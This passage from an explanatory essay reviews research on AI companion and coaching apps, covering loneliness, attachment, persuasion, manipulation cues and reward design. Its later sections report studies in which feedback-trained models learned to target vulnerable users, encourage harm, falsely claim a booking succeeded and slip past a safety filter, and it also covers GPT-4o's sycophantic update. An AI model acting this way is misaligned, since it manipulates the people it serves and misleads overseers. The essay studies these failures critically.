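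The same review describes an experiment in which students who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than students who texted with a companion chatbot. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the peers had briefly met face to face beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The result is still a useful warning, because the peers were ordinary people. A separate six-week study of college students found that a companion app designed for wellness improved their well-being compared with students who hadn't received it.

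The results look worse for heavy users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment that followed people over time and linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less socialising. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Neither link proves that chatbots caused the harm, because people who are becoming lonelier may use them more.

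These findings are compatible. *Self-Expansion Through AI* distinguishes between immediate relief from loneliness and the effects of dependent use that crowds out human contact, and suggests that people with little support from others are most at risk. The same people also have the most to gain from immediate relief. A conversation that makes the runner feel less lonely for an evening might give her the confidence to phone her sister, or make the call feel less necessary. An average over all users could hide both effects, and a developer who measured mood after each chat would see an improvement either way.

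### Telling a useful bond from dependence

De Freitas explains why companions affect people so strongly using attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe the ties between children and their parents. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he finds all four signs of attachment in users. They want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. In one study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone they knew except a family member.

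The last sign, which psychologists call a secure base, is a sensible way to judge a bond. A child with a secure base explores the playground because she knows where her mother is sitting. An app plays a similar role if talking to it helps the runner have the difficult conversation with her sister. If she tells the app about the argument every night and never calls her sister, she is getting comfort but not a secure base. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment itself as harmful. He worries more about companions that become unreliable or appear to need care in return.

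A developer can't tell a useful bond from a dependent one by measuring time in the app, because both increase it. Alliance scores don't separate them either. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who felt a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, which could describe a patient doing her exercises or a person who can't stop. Long hours don't prove harm. A housebound man who chats for two hours a day may be better off than he was, while a student who chats for 40 minutes may be skipping dinner with her flatmates to do it.

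The developer would need to know about the user's life outside the app, and could ask every few weeks whether she is seeing people as much as she wants to, whether she has told anyone else about the problem, and whether she has tried to cut down and failed. The answers would be sensitive and, like any self-report, unreliable. It may be more revealing to stop the app's messages for two weeks, keep the app available, and then ask how she has been. Therabot's trial did something similar. The daily prompts stopped after four weeks, and four weeks later the users' lead over the waiting-list group was 3.7 points, slightly larger than before.

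Therapists have an advantage over companion apps because their work normally aims at an ending. When a man who was afraid of trains can commute again, he and his therapist can see that they have finished. They may space out the last sessions to check that he manages alone. Private therapists also lose income when a client recovers, and some surely keep people too long, but an agreed goal at least gives either of them a reason to ask whether to stop. A companion app offers a bond without a goal, so it never reaches a point at which it has succeeded, and the subscription renews unless the user cancels it.

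The trials also covered limited periods. Therabot's treatment phase lasted four weeks and Kai's lasted 12, so we can infer little from them about someone in her second year of nightly conversations. A therapy-style app could follow the tested model by agreeing on a goal and a review date with the user at the start, then offering fewer check-ins as the person improves. The review could include the question "Do you still need this?", with "no" as easy to choose as "yes". A companion app has no such date, but it can let users leave the first time they say goodbye and encourage plans that don't involve it.

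Abruptly cutting off heavy users would be a poor remedy. De Freitas says sudden updates can turn an attachment into a source of anxiety, and *Disrupted Companionship* warns that people may react very differently when a companion changes or disappears. A developer who has spent a year encouraging someone to rely on an app owes that person notice, a way to keep their conversations, and time to find other company before access ends.

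## Persuasive arguments and knowledge of the user

An AI coach can influence a user without having a close bond with her. In experiments, chatbots have changed strangers' opinions in about 15 minutes, mostly by giving them a lot of information. A coach may also have information about how the user sleeps, what worries her and when she tends to give in. It can use this to give her better advice or to find the moments when she is easiest to push.

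### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each persuader moved opinions than the neutral chat did.

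| Persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

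The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. (Group averages hide a lot of variation, so the number of claims is a much poorer guide to any single conversation.)

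In the fourth experiment, people could keep a £1 bonus or give some or all of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Stories, appeals to values and reflective listening gave the human persuaders no advantage over facts, which might surprise a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing. But this is little evidence against motivational interviewing, since the persuaders were arguing for a policy they had been assigned, with strangers who hadn't asked for help.

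### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so persuasion by facts is not necessarily rational persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one reason that a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A coach that happens to find the reason the runner cares about helps her. But if the length of the list convinces her, many weak reasons would work as well as good ones, and persuading her that way is close to manipulation on the account based on worsened reasoning.

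In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants whose AI argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative than did those whose AI argued against it. A single line of hidden instructions telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead.

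An honest coach may not lose much by not trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. Only removing the facts made a clear difference.

### Eight manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer tells a model to use pressure instead. The study, done for Google DeepMind, assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to one of three conditions. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. It was told not to deceive one of these groups, and to pursue its goal with manipulative cues in the other. The table pairs the eight cues the researchers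 counted with invented messages from a running coach.

| Cue | What a coach might write |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "After all the planning we did, you stayed in." |
| Appeal to fear | "Another month like this and your heart will pay for it." |
| Maligning others | "Your friends want you to quit because they're lazy." |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | "You can't trust what people tell you about rest days." |
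| Doubt about one's perception | "You only think you're tired." |
| False promise | "One more week and you'll sleep perfectly." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else your age manages three runs." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Tonight is your last chance to save this race." |

The researchers counted cues only in the conversations about public policy, using another model as the judge. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. A model may therefore appeal to guilt even if its developer gives it only a target and never mentions guilt.

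More cues didn't reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions of the AI changed minds more than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. The openly manipulative instructions had an additional effect on one measure of belief in the finance task, where people divided an imaginary sum between two funds, and on one in the health task. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of belief, while maligning others and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

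Health is the closest of the three topics to coaching, and the AI was weakest there. People chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and one with fewer side effects. The manipulative version persuaded more people to switch preference than the cards did. The version with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

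The study does not establish that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health, which made them harder for the AI to beat. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that presenting the cards as reviews from a focus group may have made them more persuasive. Indian participants were more likely than others to act on their choice of supplement, although their beliefs had strengthened less.

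Cues are still worth counting when they don't influence the runner, because a coach that tries to frighten her has wronged her even if she ignores it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this is a process harm without an outcome harm. But the results mean that a developer can't estimate a coach's influence by counting cues, or treat a lack of influence as proof that the coach behaves well.

### Following a chatbot's advice

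Most people talk to a coach because they want advice, so whether they act on that advice may matter more than persuasion. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about their hobbies or about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

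That figure should be compared with the one for hobbies, where the chatbot also made suggestions and 59.5% of people said they had followed them. The trial also had no group who got similar advice from a friend or a leaflet. Someone who brings up her poor sleep has probably half decided to do something about it, and she may remember doing more than she did when a researcher asks. The trial is good evidence that people are willing to act on a chatbot's suggestions, but not that the chatbot persuaded them to.

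More worryingly, people were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. The trial also had stricter safeguards than most products, because a filter checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received potentially harmful advice.

Following the advice didn't clearly do people much good. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so discussing a problem produced no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. A coach judged by how much of its advice people take could therefore score well without improving their well-being.

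A model that gives advice without a goal of its own can have little effect on what people decide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the AI far more convincing than the human advisers (d = 0.91), but donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could have been due to chance.

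When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole prize to charity all 20 times. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It had apparently moved towards what each person already wanted. It endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This is a fairer comparison than the one between chatbots and a Reddit forum known for harsh verdicts. People also rated the more agreeable advisers as less manipulative.

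The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment had instructions to raise money and succeeded, while the AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment had no such instructions. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the size of the sums, but they suggest that an AI coach's influence depends heavily on a goal that the developer sets and the user can't see.

### What personal data adds

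In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, half of the chatbots that discussed problems had access to people's age and other demographic details, their survey answers, and what they had written about the problem before the conversation. This raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight percentage points. The chatbots with personal data didn't give more advice, so the most likely explanation is that their advice suited people better. The people who talked to them also felt slightly better at the follow-up than people whose chatbot had no personal data, but no better than the hobby group.

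Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personal data helps. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises two that showed clear benefits. In one, by Matz and colleagues, 1,788 people saw messages on topics including exercise, and the messages ChatGPT had tailored to them were more influential than generic ones. In the other, by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent increased the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who had no such information, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of switching from a person to a machine.

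The results are weaker in politics, where Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages and live conversations with an AI were hardly more persuasive than one generic message. That fits the idea that persuasion comes mostly from the arguments themselves. The case for a housing policy is much the same whether the reader is 30 or 60, so knowing the reader's age adds little. But a training plan that ignores a runner's sore knee is a bad plan. Personal data may therefore help more with giving advice than with changing opinions, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

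People may also credit a coach's knowledge of them for an effect that comes from familiarity. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire, and one started afresh each day. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on talking to it repeatedly than on what it knew about them, though personalisation did change how they shared information and sought advice. So even a coach with no memory could come to seem closer and wiser over several days.

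### Fitting advice and finding weak moments

A runner's coaching app has records showing that she sleeps badly before Monday meetings. It could move her hard session from Monday to Wednesday. It could also wait until eleven on Sunday night to offer her a year's subscription, because she is least likely to read the terms then. Both uses rely on the same sleep record, so a rule about which data a coach may collect wouldn't allow the first and prevent the second.

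It helps to ask whether the data change what the coach recommends or only the chance that she will say yes. Moving the hard session changes the recommendation, and the move would be better for her whoever proposed it. The Sunday offer changes only the chance that she accepts, because the subscription and price would be the same on an afternoon when she was rested. But this question is too strict on its own. A reminder at half past five also changes only her chance of going for a run, and nobody would object to it, because she chose the time and wants the help. The disclosure test separates these remaining cases. "I'm reminding you now because you asked me to" would pass, but "I'm offering you this now because you're tired" probably wouldn't.

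A coach can use personality data either way too. If it knows that the runner worries a lot, it can explain beforehand that sore legs are normal after a first long run. It can also tell her about heart attacks whenever she misses a session. A researcher who recorded only that the messages were tailored to anxious people would put both in the same category.

The experiments so far have almost entirely tested the first kind of use, fitting a message or advice to someone. Luettgau and colleagues measured mood and well-being before the conversation, so their chatbots may well have seen who was feeling low, but the aim was to give suitable advice. The chatbots in *Tailored to you* were also instructed to adapt their help to the person. Even so, the model heightened the emotion in some pilot conversations, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. The DeepMind manipulation study did not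 examine the exploitation of vulnerable people through personalised techniques, leaving that for future work.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closer to testing the use of a person's momentary state. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics they had firm views about. The system could adapt its replies to their heart rate and pupil size, and the researchers told them this only before the third of four conversations. This design could show whether a chatbot gains from sensing that someone is agitated, but with so few people it could detect only a large effect. It also couldn't separate the effect of being told from that of two rounds of practice. The chatbot also had to argue at a scheduled time, whereas a coach with a month of data can choose when to try to persuade someone.

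No trial has shown how much an AI coach would gain by approaching people when they are most vulnerable, partly because few ethics boards would let researchers identify and exploit those moments. The lack of evidence shouldn't reassure anyone about commercial products, because companies can run such tests without calling them experiments, or use a model that learns the timing by itself.

A company whose coach already uses sleep and mood data to time its offers could find out more safely by no longer using the data this way for a random half of its users, since nobody would be treated worse than before. If those users bought fewer upgrades and regretted fewer of them, the company would know that it had been selling to people when they were tired.

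### Open and hidden persuasion

A coach could also try to persuade someone without her noticing, by slipping small arguments into ordinary conversation for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

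Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

This doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker. The open conversation was about the policy, while the hidden arguments could appear only when people mentioned it, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The runner discusses running with her coach every time she opens the app, so a hidden slant towards training more, or towards buying new shoes, would come up far more often.

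The effect of disclosure is clearer in an experiment where everyone talked to the same chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. With no notice, people moved 12.6 points towards its position. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone had already realised it was AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose, the shift was only 6.3 points.

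This is close to the disclosure test in practice. Some of the influence remained after people saw the instructions, presumably because the facts were still true, but those people found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. However, the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about six points, and people may more easily forgive an AI that tries to persuade them than one instructed to hide that it is doing so.

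An AI coach can be more open about how it persuades than a political campaign can, because its user has asked for help with a goal. Telling a runner "I've been told to encourage you to run three times a week" would reveal little they didn't already know, but "I've been told to mention the premium plan when you're discouraged" would reveal that the coach was using their discouragement to sell something. A developer who expects an instruction to stop working once users read it has reason to suspect that it is manipulative.

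### From one conversation to months of coaching

These experiments mostly measured whether people changed their minds about something they hadn't thought much about. The runner already believes running is good for her, but she has to act on that belief on a wet Wednesday. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI could make them more confident. If something similar is true of personal goals, a coach might more easily talk the runner out of her race than strengthen her commitment to it. That would be a reason to be careful with discouraging remarks and to let her state her own reasons instead of listing them for her.

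The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any measurable effect on a new decision to give.

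A coach can repeat itself, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate or fade. An AI that persuades by supplying new information has little to tell a runner in the third month of coaching, when she has heard all the reasons for training and only her latest results are new. It may then have to rely more on reminders, praise and feelings of obligation, and the evidence about persuasion is little help there.

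Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in persuasion studies hasn't shown up in the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the studies suggest. A political campaign has to get voters to read its messages, and few would give a chatbot 14 minutes of attention unless someone paid them. This objection has much less force for coaching, because the runner has installed the app, answers its questions and allows it to message her during dinner.

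She also knows the coach better than participants knew their persuaders, who were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already has a relationship with. But a long relationship also helps protect the runner, because she can compare what the coach told her with what happened. If it promises that three runs a week will cure her bad Sunday nights, she'll know within a fortnight whether that was true, whereas someone who hears a false claim about housing policy may never find out.

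## What the coach is trained to maximise

The runner's coach could learn to make its sales offers on Sunday nights without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The developer only has to choose a reward, let the software try different messages, and keep the ones that increase the reward.

### Policies and expected reward

Engineers use the word "policy" for the rule a system follows. A coach's policy determines how likely the app is to send each possible message, given the information it has, such as the user's goal, her last few runs and the time of day. "Ask what got in the way whenever someone misses a session" is a simple policy. Nobody could write out a language model's policy like this, because it depends on billions of numbers inside the model.

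The expected reward of a policy is the average reward it would earn across all users, with each possible reward weighted by how often it occurs. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for raising this average. The system tries something, records the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A developer who rewrites a coach's instructions after every user survey does much the same thing by hand.

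Suppose every user rates a coach's honest replies 7 out of 10. A manipulative reply gets 10 from the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it and 2 from everyone else. With these invented numbers, a coach could raise its average rating by manipulating only the vulnerable users, if it could tell who they were.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 1.00 × 7 | 7.00 |
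| Manipulative with everyone | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 | 2.16 |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 7 | 7.06 |

A system that can't tell its users apart will learn to be honest, because manipulating everyone scores very badly. A system that can pick out the vulnerable ones gains 0.06 by manipulating only them. It doesn't need to be certain who they are, because with these ratings, manipulating a user raises the expected score whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 62.5%. On the first day, the coach has no reason to put that chance above 2% for anyone. After a month of late-night conversations, it may have enough information about some users to put the chance above 62.5%.

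In an app with a million users, this policy would manipulate 20,000 people, while the developer would see the average rating rise slightly. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no manipulation. Comparing ratings between groups wouldn't reveal the problem, because the vulnerable users now give 10 instead of 7 and look like the app's most satisfied users. To find it, the developer would need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as whether people still approve of the advice a month later.

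### Targeting simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can learn this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version.

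| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error | Claim that the booking worked |
| Politics | Asks about a political issue | Agree, however extreme the user's view |

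The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded it. This is unrealistic, particularly in therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could still do this when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

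Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it made the manipulation subtler in the booking setting. The trained model learned to talk people out of travelling rather than lie about bookings. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter could remove only the conversations it classified as harmful. In those that remained, discouraging the trip still got better feedback than admitting the error, so training reinforced it.

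The filter failed differently in the therapy setting. GPT-4o-mini could usually recognise the finished model's replies as harmful, but the model had learned to write them from borderline conversations that the filter had passed. Ordinary safety examples worked no better. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored no differently from the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A test is unlikely to trigger targeted behaviour if none of its questions resemble messages from the targeted users.

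These models were small by current standards. The researchers found similar behaviour in larger ones, but the largest, a version of Google's Gemma 2, had only 27 billion parameters. Because the users were simulated, the experiment also can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. In the advice setting, for example, users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment does show that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit such users if they exist, which is worrying for an app with millions of customers.

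### What later studies found with real users

Two later studies used feedback from real people, although neither tested whether training teaches models to single out vulnerable users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers built a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety.

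Giving the predicted hearts a small weight led real users to leave 9.7% more of them. Tripling the weight brought the increase to 28%, but helpfulness fell further, and safety was also lower than without the hearts. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The model's tone also became more "bubbly", and with too much training on hearts it kept ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the reaction to close a conversation, so the model had apparently learned to create closings. The companion apps that delayed people's goodbyes did the opposite, as one might expect if a company values the number of messages, but neither behaviour depends on what the user needs.

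In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her values with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over personal decisions. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But the risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, the subjects people take to a coach. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

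In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower when there was evidence that people had acted on a distorted value judgement or let the chatbot decide for them. Some wrote that they regretted sending messages it had drafted, including one who said "it wasn't me". Later ratings may therefore reflect some harm that immediate ratings don't, though people who go back to complain may not be typical. The study doesn't establish that training on ratings caused the risky replies, but it shows that a developer who rewarded only thumbs-up would reward some of them.

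### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User ratings contributed to the failure of an update to GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

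The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check this. It decided to trust the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

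The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people tend to prefer agreeable replies. A trial that counts approval will therefore favour a more sycophantic model when it should flag the problem. The testers' unease was useful partly because the model had not been trained on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

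This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of each change, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. The episode does show that a reward can spoil a product within days of release, even when nobody intends it and several people notice something odd beforehand.

### Ratings, minutes, steps and goals

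A coaching company could choose several other rewards. Each can rise because the coach is good, but each can also rise for worse reasons.

| Reward | A good way to raise it | A bad way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Give useful advice | Agree with whatever the runner says |
| Time in the app | Hold conversations she values | Delay her when she says goodbye |
| Steps | Suggest a walk that fits her day | Shame her into walking on a sore knee |
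| Goals met | Help her with a goal she cares about | Steer her towards easier goals |

Time in the app is the hardest target to defend for a coach. The Bloom trial's chatbot increased it more than fivefold without clearly increasing exercise. Companies often prefer to measure whether people keep coming back. *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to decide when Twitter should send notifications, and found that more users stayed with the service. But someone who stops using a coach may have finished her race and no longer need help.

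Rewarding the coach for goals met comes closest to what the runner wants, but the coach also helps choose the goals, so it could raise its score by suggesting easy ones. The developer could give harder goals more weight, as in the Vici trial. But if users rate the difficulty themselves, the coach could still raise its score by persuading them that an easy goal had been hard.

Goals also take a long time to reach. The runner gets one race result in several months, but she might rate dozens of messages in that time, and software learns faster from dozens of ratings than from one result. Han and colleagues report that long-term outcomes, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict than quick reactions. Developers are therefore tempted to reward whatever they can measure soonest.

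### How Duolingo chooses a reminder

The language-learning app Duolingo, well known for nagging its users, published an explanation in 2020 of how it chooses each day's practice reminder. Staff write a pool of messages, and a program called a bandit picks from them. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them would try many, keep track of which paid out, and gradually play the better ones more. Duolingo's program does the same with messages, counting a message as successful when the user completes a lesson.

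The company analysed about 200 million reminders to find out which messages worked. The program compares each message only with others sent to the same kind of learner. Someone with a very long streak will probably practise whatever the message says, so simply counting lessons would make messages written for people with streaks look more effective than they are. New messages also work better than familiar ones, so the program lowers the score of any message the person has seen recently and lets the score recover over time.

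*Duo, the Push, and the Bandits* (Boykis, 2022) reports that the program raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the share of new users who came back by more than 2%. The gains were modest, but Duolingo had already spent years improving its messages. Boykis, an engineer who was using the app to learn Italian, argues that the reminders work partly because the company and its users want the same thing. The company needs people to return, and people who don't practise forget what they have learned.

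That defends the goal well, but not every way of reaching it. Boykis also describes one frequent message that caused guilt every time, and Duolingo accepts that most people have probably felt "a bit guilty" about dismissing a reminder. The data Duolingo has released record whether the person responded within two hours. If a learner practises out of guilt and turns off notifications a month later, a two-hour measure won't connect that decision with the message that annoyed her.

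### Trials of learned exercise prompts

Similar programs trained to increase walking have had mixed results in trials. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily texts that a program chose to increase the next day's steps. A second got texts picked at random from the same collection, and a third got only a weekly question about mood. The table shows the researchers' estimates of daily steps, with the final figures calculated from the starting levels and gains they report.

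| Group | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen texts | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 (19%) |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 (1.6%) |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 (3.9%) |

The group with chosen texts gained 19%, but it started lowest and finished only 46 steps ahead of the group with random ones. Some of its gain may have been a return to a more normal level. The program also learned to skip the motivational message less often, on about 9% of occasions compared with 24% in the random group, so people may have responded to getting more texts as well as better ones.

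*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial that Google ran with Fitbit users. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 people to receive no messages, random messages, messages matched to a survey about what stopped them exercising, or messages chosen by a learning program. Each day, the program chose one of six themes and one of two times of day. Its reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual level. It followed its best guess 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random to keep learning.

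The analysis covered 7,711 people. After a month, people sent learned messages were walking 296 more steps a day than people sent none, relative to each group's starting level, and 218 more than people sent random messages. The 296-step lead is roughly 5% of their baseline of about 5,600 steps. By the second month, the leads had shrunk to 210 and 147. None of the trial's four main comparisons, all made at two months, was statistically significant. The 210-step lead would have passed the usual threshold, but it wasn't one of the four.

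Messages matched to the survey did no better than random ones, partly because many relied on people having stairs or pavements nearby. The best argument for letting a coach learn from results is that it can correct a mistake like that without anyone having to notice it. On this evidence, though, the benefit is a few hundred steps a day, and it may fade.

Neither program had much opportunity to manipulate anyone. In both trials, the program could choose only from messages that people had checked, and the examples were mild, such as "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". Aguilera and colleagues' program also had each person's depression score, but it could do little harm with the score when its messages were so mild. A language model that wrote its own texts for the same reward could send a far wider range of messages, including ones that work best on people who feel worthless.

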